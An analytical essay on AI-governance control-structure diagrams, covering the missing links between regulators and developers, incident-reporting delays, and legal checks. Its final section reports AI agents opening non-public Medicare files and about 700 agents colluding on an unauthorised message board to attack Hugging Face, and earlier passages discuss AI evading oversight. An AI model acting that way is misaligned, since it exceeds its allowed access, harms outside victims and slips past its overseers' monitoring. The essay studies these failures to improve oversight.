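The three main diagrams have different numbers of levels, and a level in one rarely matches a level in another. All three include the company that builds the model, so a comparison can start there. In the political-economy diagram, the company is one box about halfway down. In the development-and-operation diagram, it fills the three boxes between society and the agent. The developer diagram shows only the inside of the company, so even the oversight team at the top works for the company.

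Drawing the company's boundary in the same place on each diagram shows which of the other actors are inside the company and which are outside it. Sourbut describes this kind of adjustment as zooming. An analyst can open a box to see the people and processes in it, or draw a bigger box around several related boxes.

### Which actors have a box

Fixing the list of actors beforehand helps, because a list taken from one diagram would make the others look incomplete. In the table below, "separate" means an actor has its own box or entry, and "merged" means it is part of a larger one. Sourbut ends his description of society with "and so on", which could cover anybody, so an actor counts as merged only if he names it or describes its work. For the political-economy diagram, the entries follow the list of controllers in *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, because the drawing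 shows only the main ones. The last column covers the 21-row table by Carlucci and colleagues, which includes people their drawing leaves out.

| Actor | Development-and-operation diagram | Political-economy diagram | Developer diagram | 21-row table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Legislatures | Merged (society) | Separate (US Congress) | Absent | Absent |
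| Regulators | Merged (society) | Separate | Absent | Absent, except as a recipient |
| Safety institutes | Absent | Separate | Absent | Absent |
| Courts and insurers | Merged (society) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Investors | Absent | Separate | Absent | Absent |
| Compute suppliers | Absent | Separate | Absent | Absent |
| Company leadership | Separate | Merged (laboratory) | Absent | Separate (safety officer) |
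| Internal safety staff | Merged (deployment and monitoring) | Merged (laboratory) | Separate | Separate |
| Engineers | Merged (research and development) | Merged (laboratory) | Separate | Separate (reviewers and approvers) |
| Deployed model | Separate | Absent | Separate | Separate |
| Users | Separate | Merged (workers, consumers and citizens) | Merged (engineer) | Absent |

No actor has its own box in both the political-economy diagram and the developer diagram. Of the three diagrams, only the development-and-operation diagram has a box for company leadership, which makes it the natural one to use for connecting the other two.

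Some of these entries are debatable. The political-economy diagram includes the European Commission, so someone who counts the European Union as an international body would change the first row. The "global polity" at the top is a public, not an organisation, and international inspectors appear only among the remedies. Congress has an entry, but the European Parliament doesn't. ccabos also lists lawsuits among the things that controllers send and receive, but includes no court.

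Actors left out of a diagram can still affect the analysis. The losses that Carlucci and colleagues want to prevent include damage to the company's reputation, shareholder value and legal standing. The public, investors and regulators therefore help determine what counts as harm, although none of them has a box. The analysis treats them only as groups the company could disappoint and leaves out any power they have to give it orders.

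The number of absences is a poor measure of a diagram's quality. Seven of the twelve rows concern actors outside the company, so the developer diagram was bound to have many absences. If the rows had instead listed internal safeguards, such as the sandbox, the command filter and the AI code reviewer, the political-economy diagram's column would have been empty.

The last two columns also differ, even though they come from the same paper. The engineer who gives the agent its tasks has a box in the drawing but no row in the table. The table's engineering staff are the people who review code and approve commands. The safety officer is in the table but not in the drawing. In the drawing, the oversight team or the engineer can shut down one running copy of the agent. The table includes a broader power, to pause or restrict use of the model, but doesn't show who holds it. A reader who saw only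 the drawing might conclude that the company had settled who can stop the model.

### Which links run both ways

Authors label links differently, so classifying links by what they do is safer. For example, an incident report is feedback in the political-economy diagram, but Carlucci and colleagues list it as a control action. In the next table, orders, money and permissions count as control, and information for a controller as feedback, whatever the author calls them.

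| Link | Development-and-operation diagram | Political-economy diagram | Developer diagram and 21-row table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and developer | Control only | Both, but the developer selects the feedback | Feedback only; 15 days, 24 hours or quarterly |
| Investors and developer | Absent | Both; funding rounds are quarterly | Absent |
| Competition authorities and compute suppliers | Absent | Both; evidence takes years, contracts are quarterly | Absent |
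| Labour ministries and workers | Absent | Both; statistics are quarterly or annual, retraining takes years | Absent |
| Leadership and the work below it | Both; no delay stated | Inside one box | Control only |
| Safety staff and model | Both; no delay stated | Inside one box | Both; about 30 minutes |
| Engineers and model | Control only | Inside one box | Both; no delay stated |

Sourbut describes both directions for only a few links, including the one between leadership and the work below it. Objectives, design limits and resources go down, and status updates, reports and results come back. Carlucci and colleagues show only one direction for the same link, because the documents don't specify what information the safety officer uses.

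The first row matters most for governance. The development-and-operation diagram shows society keeping companies in order but no specified information returning to society. The 21-row table includes reports to the government but no order from it, although the reporting duties come from a law.

Fifteen of the 21 rows have both a named controller and some feedback, though in two of them part of this is only implied. The other six lack one or both. All fifteen complete rows begin and end inside the company. The two rows that lead outside it, the incident report and the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk, are incomplete, so the published documents are least complete where a company's controls would have to connect with anyone else's.

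Only three of the 21 rows give a time, and the three figures mean different things. The 30 minutes before a human review is a company's own figure. The 15 days or 24 hours for an incident report is a legal deadline, which a company might miss or report well before. "Quarterly" is how often summaries are sent, so a summary could describe something that happened almost three months earlier.

### Following one incident report

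Suppose a coding agent copies a file of passwords to a server outside the company. The diagrams differ in how a report of the incident reaches the government.

The 21-row table covers the first steps in detail. If the monitoring system passes the session to a human reviewer, the reviewer can escalate it to the incident-response team. An employee who notices the copying can reach the same team through a chat channel or an anonymous one, but the documents don't mention any reply.

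The incident-response team then decides how thoroughly to investigate and what to do. Carlucci and colleagues list five possible responses: undoing the damage, patching the security or monitoring systems, changing the model's training, using the incident in research, and telling the public. Reporting to the regulator is listed in a separate row, where the controller field is empty. That row shows that the report draws on the company's incident-response work, but not how much detail it must include, so the regulator might get the full session log or one paragraph.

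The political-economy diagram covers what happens to the report as it leaves the laboratory. It treats the whole laboratory as the sender, so it can't show who inside writes the report. ccabos identifies the recipients as the AI Safety Institute, the European AI Office, the press and the public, who all depend on what the laboratory chooses to disclose. The log records that the agent copied a password file. The report might describe "unexpected file activity during an internal task", which could be accurate and still leave the regulator unaware that the passwords need changing. ccabos thinks this filtering explains why the press keeps discovering things that the laboratories already knew.

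In the development-and-operation diagram, the report would travel along the line between company leadership and society. The diagram doesn't specify who would receive it, because regulators, courts and insurers share a box. The recipient makes a large difference, because a regulator might order a repair, an insurer might raise the premium, and a court might do nothing until somebody sued. The diagram is more useful for examining what happens after delivery, since Sourbut asks whether a regulator has enough staff to understand the report and whether it would choose to act.

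Together, the three accounts supply most of what an analyst would need to describe the link: the evidence, the recipients, a deadline, and the ways a recipient might fail to respond. They don't identify the sender, so outsiders can't check whether the person who writes the report sees the original log or a version edited by someone with an interest in the next release.

The deadline also limits the report's use. Fifteen days is 720 times as long as the 30 minutes before a human review. In the earlier example of the late stop order, other programs began using the agent's harmful change after 40 minutes. A regulator that hears about such a change even a day later can't prevent it. It can still order a repair, warn other developers or change its rules, so the report belongs to a slower loop than the company's own monitoring.

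### The missing link between regulator and company

If the three diagrams fitted together, a reader could follow an order from the legislature to the model. The closest one can get is this:

```
  CONGRESS
      |
  REGULATOR                        political-economy diagram
      |
  FRONTIER LABORATORY
      :
      :   (the same company, opened up)
      :
  COMPANY LEADERSHIP
      |                            development-and-operation
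  DEPLOYMENT AND MONITORING        diagram
      
      ?   (no link in any of the diagrams)
      
  SAFETY AND SECURITY OVERSIGHT
      |                            developer diagram
  CODING AGENT
```

Even the top of this chain takes some interpretation, because ccabos lists Congress and the agencies side by side, as parts of one state. The link between them comes from the scenario about outdated thresholds, in which a legislature passes a law and a regulator applies it.

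Joining the diagrams in the middle is reasonable, because the laboratory in one is the same kind of company as those in the three boxes of the other, and Sourbut's line from society leads to the laboratory's leadership. But the lower join doesn't work, because the developer diagram shows no controller above the oversight team. The team might belong to Sourbut's deployment and monitoring, or it might answer directly to leadership.

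One diagram can serve as the inside of a box in another only if every arrow that reaches the edge of the box connects to somebody inside it. In the political-economy diagram, the laboratory receives rules from governments and money from investors, but nobody in the developer diagram receives either. The 21-row table doesn't supply the missing links, since none of its controllers is outside the company. The missing role is more likely to be in or near company leadership than in research and development or society, which Sourbut suggests as the obvious boxes to open next.

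As a result, none of these drawings shows which person or team inside a developer receives a regulator's order. To carry out the invented hold order, somebody would have to work out which versions of the model it covers and instruct several groups of staff. One group would have to close public access, another would have to stop the copies that employees are using, and a third would have to tell the cloud companies that also serve the model. If the order went straight to the oversight team in the developer diagram, the team could use the two control actions it has there, which are to shut down a running copy and to replace the agent's output with that of a trusted model. Neither would withdraw the model from the public or stop an engineer from starting another copy.

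The safety officer is the best candidate in the 21-row table to receive the order, because that person can restrict the scope of deployment. In a real company, a general counsel or chief executive might be just as likely to receive it, though neither appears in the table. Companies may have settled this internally, but the published diagrams don't show who sends the incident report or who receives the order.

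Barrett and colleagues' control loop includes regulators only as a source of limits for the human controller. In one of their loss scenarios, these limits never arrive in usable form. A regulator may have issued no guidance, perhaps because governments or companies couldn't agree on an acceptable level of risk, or its guidance may be too vague for an operator to turn into concrete limits. Guidance can also reach the company without anyone building it into the operator's decisions. Someone in the company would have to do that work, but the loop has no separate role for it.

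Mylius's two diagrams don't fill the gap either, because they stop at the company's edge. To fill it, an analyst would have to find out who receives an order, who has the power to carry it out, and who confirms to the regulator that it has worked. These could be three different people. A practice order sent outside office hours would show how long the sequence takes.

The diagrams also cover different models. The developer diagram concerns an agent that a company uses on its own code, whereas most of the rules in the political-economy diagram concern models on sale or about to be released. An order forbidding a release might not affect a copy the company already uses internally. Anyone combining the diagrams has to check that the laws in the political-economy diagram apply to the model in the developer diagram.

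### What would change each drawing

A reader can see what a diagram's boundary includes or leaves out by imagining a change in the world and asking which diagrams would have to change.

| Change | Diagram that would show it |
|---|---|
| A company names the executive who can pause a model | The 21-row table |
| A cloud company ends its contract with a laboratory | The political-economy diagram |
| A government makes testing by its safety institute compulsory | The political-economy diagram |
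| A company starts selling its internal coding agent to customers | The developer diagram would need a new box; the development-and-operation diagram already has one |

Each of these could affect safety, but none would change all the diagrams. Someone who wants to know whether a stop order can arrive in time needs the company diagram, because the relevant delays are in minutes and a diagram of society can't show them. Even a perfect diagram of a company's monitoring system would not show whether investors can push the company into an early release. The development-and-operation diagram has less detail than either, but it is the only one in which a reader can follow a single AI from its user up through the company to society.

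The contents of a diagram also depend on who draws it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* treats the choice of what to include as partly political. Its research team studied a tool that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare, and asked eight people from the city government, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices to help map the system. Their contributions revealed hazards that the team could not have seen from the city's public register of algorithms alone, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

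A similar hazard appears in the diagrams of frontier AI. The Dutch ombudsmen get their authority from the city council and can investigate on a citizen's behalf. Sourbut describes a user but no route from the user to a regulator or court. ccabos includes lawsuits but not courts, and the developer diagram has no customers. In all three, a person harmed by a model would have trouble finding someone who must hear the complaint and can make the developer respond.

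## Checking whether a reported gap was already known

A control structure diagram can show a real gap that was already known. Lawyers and policy researchers were looking for weaknesses in AI governance before anyone published these diagrams. If they had already found the same gaps, an analyst could save weeks by reading their work instead of drawing a control structure. To find out, one has to look for each reported gap in analyses done without STAMP.

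### What to compare the gaps with

The closest comparison is *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which appeared five months before the developer diagram and also deals with models that a company uses in-house. It examines the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It reports three problems: the rules may not cover in-house models at all, assessments happen at fixed moments although the models keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves which in-house models exist or what those models can do.

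*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) is broader. It reviews the literature on five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, following the international standard ISO 31000. It sorts the problems into those where experts disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to apply what experts agree on. To keep the scope manageable, it leaves out monitoring, reporting and related governance matters. Most of the gaps reported from the diagrams concern those matters, so a gap could be missing from the paper and still be well known.

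The 2023 policy proposal *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) argues that governments need ways to set safety standards, see what developers are doing, and enforce compliance. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

Two other works help check particular gaps. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists on how outsiders could detect an AI operating beyond human control. It was published in June 2026, the same month as Carlucci and colleagues' paper, so agreement between the two doesn't show that a gap was known earlier. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* analyses when European law requires a company to report an incident.

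Almost any gap matches an older one if the description is loose enough. "Regulators lack information", for example, would cover half of the gaps found with the diagrams. A gap therefore counts as already known only if another analysis identifies the same actor who should act, the same missing order or information, and the same consequence. If the other analysis has the consequence but not the actor, link or delay, the diagram is more precise. "Not found elsewhere" means only that there is no match in Kwon and Casper or in the summaries of the other papers. A search of law or finance journals could still find one.

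### Ten gaps and their closest matches

| Reported gap | Where it comes from | Closest match elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has named authority to narrow deployment | 21-row table | Anderljung and colleagues: companies should update safeguards when new dangers appear | Not found elsewhere |
| Security policies have no named author | 21-row table | Kwon and Casper: small changes add up without triggering a new assessment | Stated more precisely |
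| Control actions have no named executor | 21-row table | Kwon and Casper: nobody outside can verify the summaries the law requires | Stated more precisely |
| AI can act on its overseers | Development-and-operation diagram | Anderljung and colleagues: models may evade human control | Stated more precisely |
| Safety frameworks bind only the company that wrote them | Political-economy diagram | Anderljung and colleagues: self-regulation is unlikely to be enough | Already known |
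| Companies filter what outsiders learn about incidents | Political-economy diagram | Kwon and Casper: regulators have to take the company's account on trust | Already known |
| Investors rely on benchmarks the laboratory chose | Political-economy diagram | None | Not found elsewhere |
| Competition law misses compute contracts | Political-economy diagram | None | Not found elsewhere, but probably known to competition authorities |
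| Legal thresholds go stale | Political-economy diagram | Anderljung and colleagues: compute alone is a poor guide to which models need rules | Already known |
| Interventions come too late | Developer diagram | Kwon and Casper: periodic checks lag behind a changing model | Stated more precisely |

The first three gaps come from the STECA table, not from the developer diagram itself.

### Where the diagrams add precision

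SB 53's requirement for quarterly risk summaries allows a comparison of methods, because two papers examined it and raised different objections. Kwon and Casper object that the state receives the summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. Carlucci and colleagues object that the documents don't name who writes them. If a summary reported that no model got around its monitoring that quarter and an official doubted it, the official would need both the data that Kwon and Casper found missing and the name that Carlucci and colleagues found missing, to know whom to question about how the company looked.

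Both papers also describe small changes that add up. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and giving it new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, although the company judged each change too small to report. Carlucci and colleagues describe permissions and alert rules changing in the same way. Kwon and Casper blame the company's freedom to decide what counts as a substantial change, which a legislator could restrict, while Carlucci and colleagues blame the fact that no one is in charge of the policies as a whole, which a company could fix quickly.

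The idea that an AI might work against its overseers is older than any of the diagrams. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities a model might have. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they assess the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Sourbut's *Engineering a Safer World* adds the routes by which an AI could also weaken regulators, courts and public debate. Sourbut also expects automation to leave fewer insiders. In their legal analysis, Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because they think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. If Sourbut is right, that protection will lose much of its value without any change in the law.

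Leveson's theory covered time lags before anyone applied it to AI, and Sourbut quotes a passage about them from *Engineering a Safer World*. Kwon and Casper likewise describe quarterly reports as snapshots of a moving target. The developer analysis goes further by attaching a delay to a specific stop order. OpenAI had already published the 30-minute review time, so STPA added the question of whether the order would still arrive in time.

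Of Carlucci and colleagues' main findings, the missing authority to narrow deployment seems the most likely to be new. Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 that companies repeat their risk assessments and update safeguards when they learn something significant about a deployed model, but their summary doesn't assign that job to anyone inside the company. The finding is also the least secure, because in Carlucci and colleagues' own table the safety officer can restrict the scope of deployment, so it may be a mistake even if nobody else has reported it.

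Checking other analyses can also remove all or part of a reported gap. The 21-row table records no return channel for employees who report worrying behaviour by a model. According to Kwon and Casper, SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and give monthly updates on the investigation. This duty covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the gap remains for everyone else. Still, SB 53 was one of the table's sources, so the row should at least mention the duty.

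The verdicts on investors and competition law are the weakest, since researchers who study AI safety rules have little reason to write about either. The literature on venture capital and securities law is the natural place to check the gap on investors. There is already reason to doubt the gap on competition law, because in January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The agency was therefore looking at more than mergers, though it may lack the power to stop a harmful contract.

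### Where the legal analyses are more precise

When a gap was already known, the other analyses often explain it better than the diagram does. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* describes how incident evidence reaches outsiders only in the laboratory's own wording. Kwon and Casper show which documents cause this. Under the European code, a company must submit the detailed report on a model's abilities when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process, plus reports of serious incidents.

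Some incidents may not have to be reported to the regulator. LawAI discusses one that would trigger no reporting duty because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has partly closed this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. A diagram that shows reporting as one upward arrow labelled "incident reports" would look the same before and after that change.

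The legal analysis also corrects ccabos's account of self-binding frameworks, which contrasts frameworks that a company enforces on itself with those that an outside body enforces. Kwon and Casper describe cases in between. The European code lets companies define their own risk tiers and their own criteria for acceptable risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish frameworks but let them choose which modifications to a model are large enough to disclose. A regulator could therefore enforce every word of a framework and still be enforcing a standard the company wrote. ccabos adds that the public loses trust when people notice this.

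Anderljung and colleagues had already raised the problem of stale thresholds in 2023. They wrote that better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model without the most computing power, so the scope of the rules should depend on more than compute. ccabos adds only a yearly rate, without a source. The standing body that ccabos proposes is also much like Kwon and Casper's suggestion to let an agency revise the criteria as practice changes.

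### Gaps the diagrams missed

Anyone who draws an arrow from a regulator to a developer assumes that the regulator knows whom it regulates. Kwon and Casper found that regulators often don't know this for in-house models. A regulator needs to know how much computing power a model took to train, or how a company uses the model, before it can establish that the law applies. But it can't compel the company to provide that information until the law applies.

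The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but only from companies they know to ask. It also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to models kept in-house. New York's law requires large developers to register every two years, so the state knows which companies to contact but not which models they run.

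Undefined terms can also create gaps. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. Presumably one engineer trying a model for an afternoon doesn't count and having a model write most of the company's code does, but the laws don't settle the cases in between, such as 50 engineers using a model every day for a month. The developer diagram can't show this gap because it starts with the agent already in use.

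Other omissions result from drawing the model as a single box. A company can assess one model and then adapt copies of it for coding, research and customer data. As each copy changes in its own way, the assessment may soon describe none of them. Kwon and Casper also warn that foreign states may try to steal the best in-house models, and that competition discourages companies from paying for adequate protection. Carlucci and colleagues count theft as a loss, but the security they assume for their generic developer isn't designed to stop a state.

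Bollinger and colleagues identify a gap at the edge of the company, where the organisations that can see an AI agent's traffic aren't the ones watching for dangerous AI. An agent that depends on a frontier model has to send its requests through one of a few cloud providers, whose traffic records might reveal that it had copied itself or was operating where it shouldn't. The political-economy diagram includes both cloud companies and the AI Safety Institute, but none of its five mismatches concerns information passing between them.

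Ziosi and colleagues treat choosing how much risk to accept as a distinct task and count disagreement among scientists as a separate class of open problem. STPA can show that a safety officer receives no measurement of a model's tendency to deceive, but not whether a reliable measurement exists. If none does, a new reporting channel will only give the officer unreliable measurements.

### What the authors claim for their methods

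Carlucci and colleagues say that their methods reveal problems that tests of models would miss. This is true, and it supports their claim that the methods complement model tests, but it's unsurprising, because a test of whether a model can write malware isn't designed to reveal who files the company's incident reports. They explain that they chose this comparison because model testing is the dominant approach and no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI exists to compare with. They could still have compared their findings with other governance research. Their reference list includes several governance papers, but not Kwon and Casper's, and they don't check their 50 or so gaps against any of them. They also make the stronger claim that they identify hazardous scenarios which current frameworks don't address, but other researchers could already have found those scenarios.

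ccabos aims higher, promising "more than an essay can deliver". The opponent is the "strategic essay" on AI, but the chapter names no such essay and illustrates the type with sentences of its own. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from three years earlier, is a counterexample to the complaint that such writing offers nothing to act on. It recommends registration, reporting duties, outside scrutiny of models, and an authority that can punish violations, all without a control structure. It even has proposals for the gap that ccabos finds and leaves without a remedy, the filtering of incidents: disclosure rules, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers.

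ccabos also claims that checking every control action against STPA's four kinds of fault gives an exhaustive list of what could go wrong. It can be exhaustive only for the actions the analyst wrote down. Later in the chapter, ccabos concedes that the method may miss failures involving several loops at once or actors outside the model.

The chapter suggests a useful test for one of its gaps. If investors can't judge the laboratories they fund, they should sometimes accept claims about a model's abilities that later fail an independent evaluation. Somebody could compare the claims made at each funding round with the results of later independent evaluations. This would show whether the gap has consequences, which matters more to most readers than who noticed it first.

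Researchers who don't use STAMP also overstate their originality. Bollinger and colleagues report that staff review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and say that no existing technical framework addresses this. Carlucci and colleagues described the same decline that month, and Barrett and colleagues had already listed complacency and dependence as causes of losing control. Researchers in both groups seem to be reading too little of each other's work.

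### An experiment that could settle it

Mylius had only a sketch to compare his analysis with. In a fairer test, independent teams would get the same documents and the same amount of time, and only some would draw a control structure. The published work on these diagrams includes no such experiment on frontier AI governance.

A test of whether the diagram helps people find gaps would need three groups. One would look for gaps however its members liked. Another would follow a checklist based on ordinary risk management, such as the five stages in Ziosi and colleagues' review. The third would draw a control structure and search it for missing controllers, orders and feedback. Without the checklist group, a good result for the diagram might only show that using any list is better than using none. Learning STPA takes time, so the other groups should get equally long training in something useful,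 such as AI law.

Each group would need several teams. Different analysts may draw different structures from the same sources, so the result of a contest between one team with a diagram and one without would mostly depend on who was on the teams. The organisers should assign people at random, spread the lawyers and engineers evenly, and exclude anyone who has read the published diagrams or the papers that report the same gaps. They also need one rule on AI assistance, since a group would have an unfair advantage if it alone used language models.

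The documents should describe an invented developer, because nobody knows the full list of gaps in a real one. The organisers could write its safety framework, incident procedure and applicable law, and plant 20 gaps in them. Some should be the kind that control structures show well, such as a pause that nobody has authority to order. Others should be the kind lawyers find, such as an undefined word that determines when a duty begins. If safety engineers planted all the gaps, the test would favour their method.

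Every team would report its findings in the same format, stating who should act, what is missing, what could happen, and which passage supports it. The teams would not hand in their drawings, so that judges couldn't tell which method produced a finding. Judges would then count the planted gaps each team found and the false alarms it raised. Both numbers matter. Suppose an average team without a diagram finds 9 of the 20 gaps and raises 3 false alarms, while an average team with one finds 12 and raises 10. The proportion of correct findings is

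9 / (9 + 3) = 75% without the diagram, and 12 / (12 + 10) ≈ 55% with it.

The diagram helped those teams find three more gaps but also led them to report seven more false alarms. That might be acceptable to a company that can check a finding with one phone call, but not to a regulator that has to open a formal inquiry for each one.

A second round on real documents would be useful, since planted gaps may be easier to find than natural ones. Judges could check whether each finding appears in earlier governance research and ask the company whether it is true. A company could also keep the lists of findings and check later which ones, if acted on, would have prevented an incident. Google's pilot, which Mylius describes, used a similar measure after the fact. Sealing the lists beforehand would prevent anyone from improving them in hindsight.

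The teams might also find similar numbers of gaps but of different kinds. If the teams with a diagram mostly found missing owners and feedback, and the others mostly found undefined terms and exemptions, it would make sense to use both methods on the same documents. The two readings of SB 53 already suggest this pattern, but the analysts had different training, sources and purposes, and only a controlled comparison could show how much of the difference comes from the method.

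## Checking a diagram against the law, incidents and other analysts

Comparing a diagram with other research shows whether its findings are new, but new findings can still be wrong. The law behind an arrow may have changed since the analyst drew it. News of an accident may travel by a route missing from the diagram. Another analyst might have drawn a different diagram from the same documents. A reader can check for all three problems without carrying out an STPA.

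### Comparing the arrows with the law

A reader can check each arrow between a government and a developer by finding the legal provision behind it and noting who holds the power, when it begins, and what happens to a company that refuses. The start date matters most in Europe, where the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

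California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This contradicts the statement in *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* that no outside party has standing to enforce a laboratory's safety framework and no court will hear a violation.

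| Statement in a diagram or its text | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| The US AI Safety Institute evaluates models (political-economy diagram) | The body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its testing is still voluntary |
| No outsider or court can enforce a laboratory's framework (political-economy diagram) | Wrong in California |
| A laboratory can amend its framework whenever it likes (political-economy diagram) | Still true, but SB 53 makes a large developer publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days |
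| Outsiders depend on what the laboratory discloses about incidents (political-economy diagram) | Incomplete: the Commission can demand documents, and California also accepts incident reports from the public |
| Only new legislation can update a legal threshold (political-economy diagram) | Wrong in the EU, where the Commission can amend the compute threshold; right in California, where a state department can only recommend changes |
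| Society controls companies but receives no specified information (development-and-operation diagram) | Incomplete: both laws require reports |
| No government gives the company an order (21-row table) | Out of date since 2 August 2026 |

Part of the argument about self-binding frameworks still holds after these corrections. A laboratory can still raise its own release threshold just before a funding round, although it can no longer do so quietly. The size of the penalty matters too, but a diagram would show the European and Californian penalties as the same downward arrow. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the Californian maximum for one violation.

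The last row of the table needs some qualification. Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026, before the Commission's powers took effect. But the Act was one of their sources and already contained those powers, so they could have listed the order as a planned control action. The order also applies only to models on the European market, so it might not cover a coding agent that the company uses in-house.

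Most of the bodies named in the political-economy diagram, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the European AI Office, still have the names it gives them. The American institute was renamed in June 2025, so a chapter written in 2026 should have used the new name. The mistake is harmless to a reader who only wants to know that a testing body exists, but someone looking for its current agreements or staff would search under the wrong name.

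State laws outside California require more attention to dates. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as "recent and pending" laws. An arrow based on the Illinois bill should therefore show the date each duty begins, and count as planned until then. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration starts in November 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. A diagram of American law drawn in October 2026 could be out of date by the end of the year.

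A federal law could change more than that. Khan's commentary examines a proposal that OpenAI published in June 2026, under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. In a control structure diagram, CAISI would receive feedback but could not send orders back, like the FDA's surveillance office in the Vioxx case. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If five laboratories each released four models a year and CAISI could finish only 12 evaluations on time, eight of the 20 models would be released without a completed evaluation. Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. That would add a downward arrow to the diagram for the government's orders to developers, including orders to narrow an existing deployment.

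OpenAI's proposal would also override the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could override them before the federal evaluation methods exist, because doing so takes only a sentence of legislation, while the methods take years to build. The diagram would then lose California's arrows, and the federal arrows replacing them would lead to an agency that couldn't yet do the evaluations.

### Two incidents from 2026

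An analyst can check a diagram against the channels that should exist by law and the ones people actually use during incidents. Two incidents from 2026 can be traced this way. The comparison below is a new test of the diagrams, not a finding by their authors.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Since OpenAI found out at some point between 1 and 31 August, the delay divides as follows:

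84 days = 44 to 74 days before OpenAI knew + 40 to 10 days before it told the government

Even the shortest possible time to discovery, 44 days, is more than 2,000 times the 30 minutes that the 21-row table gives for a human to review a flagged session. The two figures measure different things, because the 30 minutes apply only after an automated monitor has flagged something. A reviewer can handle the cases they receive quickly and still never receive the important one. The dates alone don't show where in the loop the fault was, since the monitor may have missed the session, a filter may have discarded the warning, or nobody may have been monitoring that agent at all.

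The other incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This was much faster than in the Medicare case. One likely reason is that Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public, although the order of events doesn't prove that the disclosure led OpenAI to its own agents.

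| Link | Incident | Do the diagrams include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents to company staff | Both; it either failed or worked late | Yes, in both company analyses |
| Developer to the government whose system the agent entered | Medicare, 10 September | Only in part: they show reports to regulators, not to an affected foreign government |
| Victim to the public | Hugging Face, 16 July | No |
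| Victim or public to the developer | Hugging Face, between 16 and 20 July | No |
| Agent to agent | Hugging Face, during the attack | No |

The diagrams are best at the channel that let OpenAI down, internal monitoring. They lack the channel that seems to have worked. An analyst could add it with one more box:

```
       DEVELOPER  <---------------+
           |                      |  complaint or
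           |                      |  public disclosure
           v                      |
         AGENT  ----------->  OWNER OF AN
                  enters      OUTSIDE SYSTEM
```

This box is missing partly because the company analyses don't extend beyond the company, as Mylius says of his own in the talk *STPA & AI Control*. In the Medicare case, the agent opened files in someone else's system. The political-economy diagram has a wider boundary, but it shows the foreign governments outside its main blocs as partners whose cooperation the larger states need, not as possible victims.

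The Hugging Face case also requires a correction to the political-economy chapter, which says that evidence of an incident first exists inside the laboratory, and that the laboratory then decides how to describe it to outsiders. In this case, outsiders knew about the attack before OpenAI had established that its agents were responsible. A rule forcing laboratories to disclose what they know would have produced nothing before 20 July, but information might have come out sooner if laboratories had been required to answer a victim's questions and keep the logs needed to answer them.

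Agents also communicated in a way that no diagram shows. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The developer diagram shows the agents as one box with a single line to the people above. Someone using it might check whether the engineer can stop an agent, without checking whether that agent has already passed its plan to several hundred others. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework doesn't yet fully cover multiple agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller.

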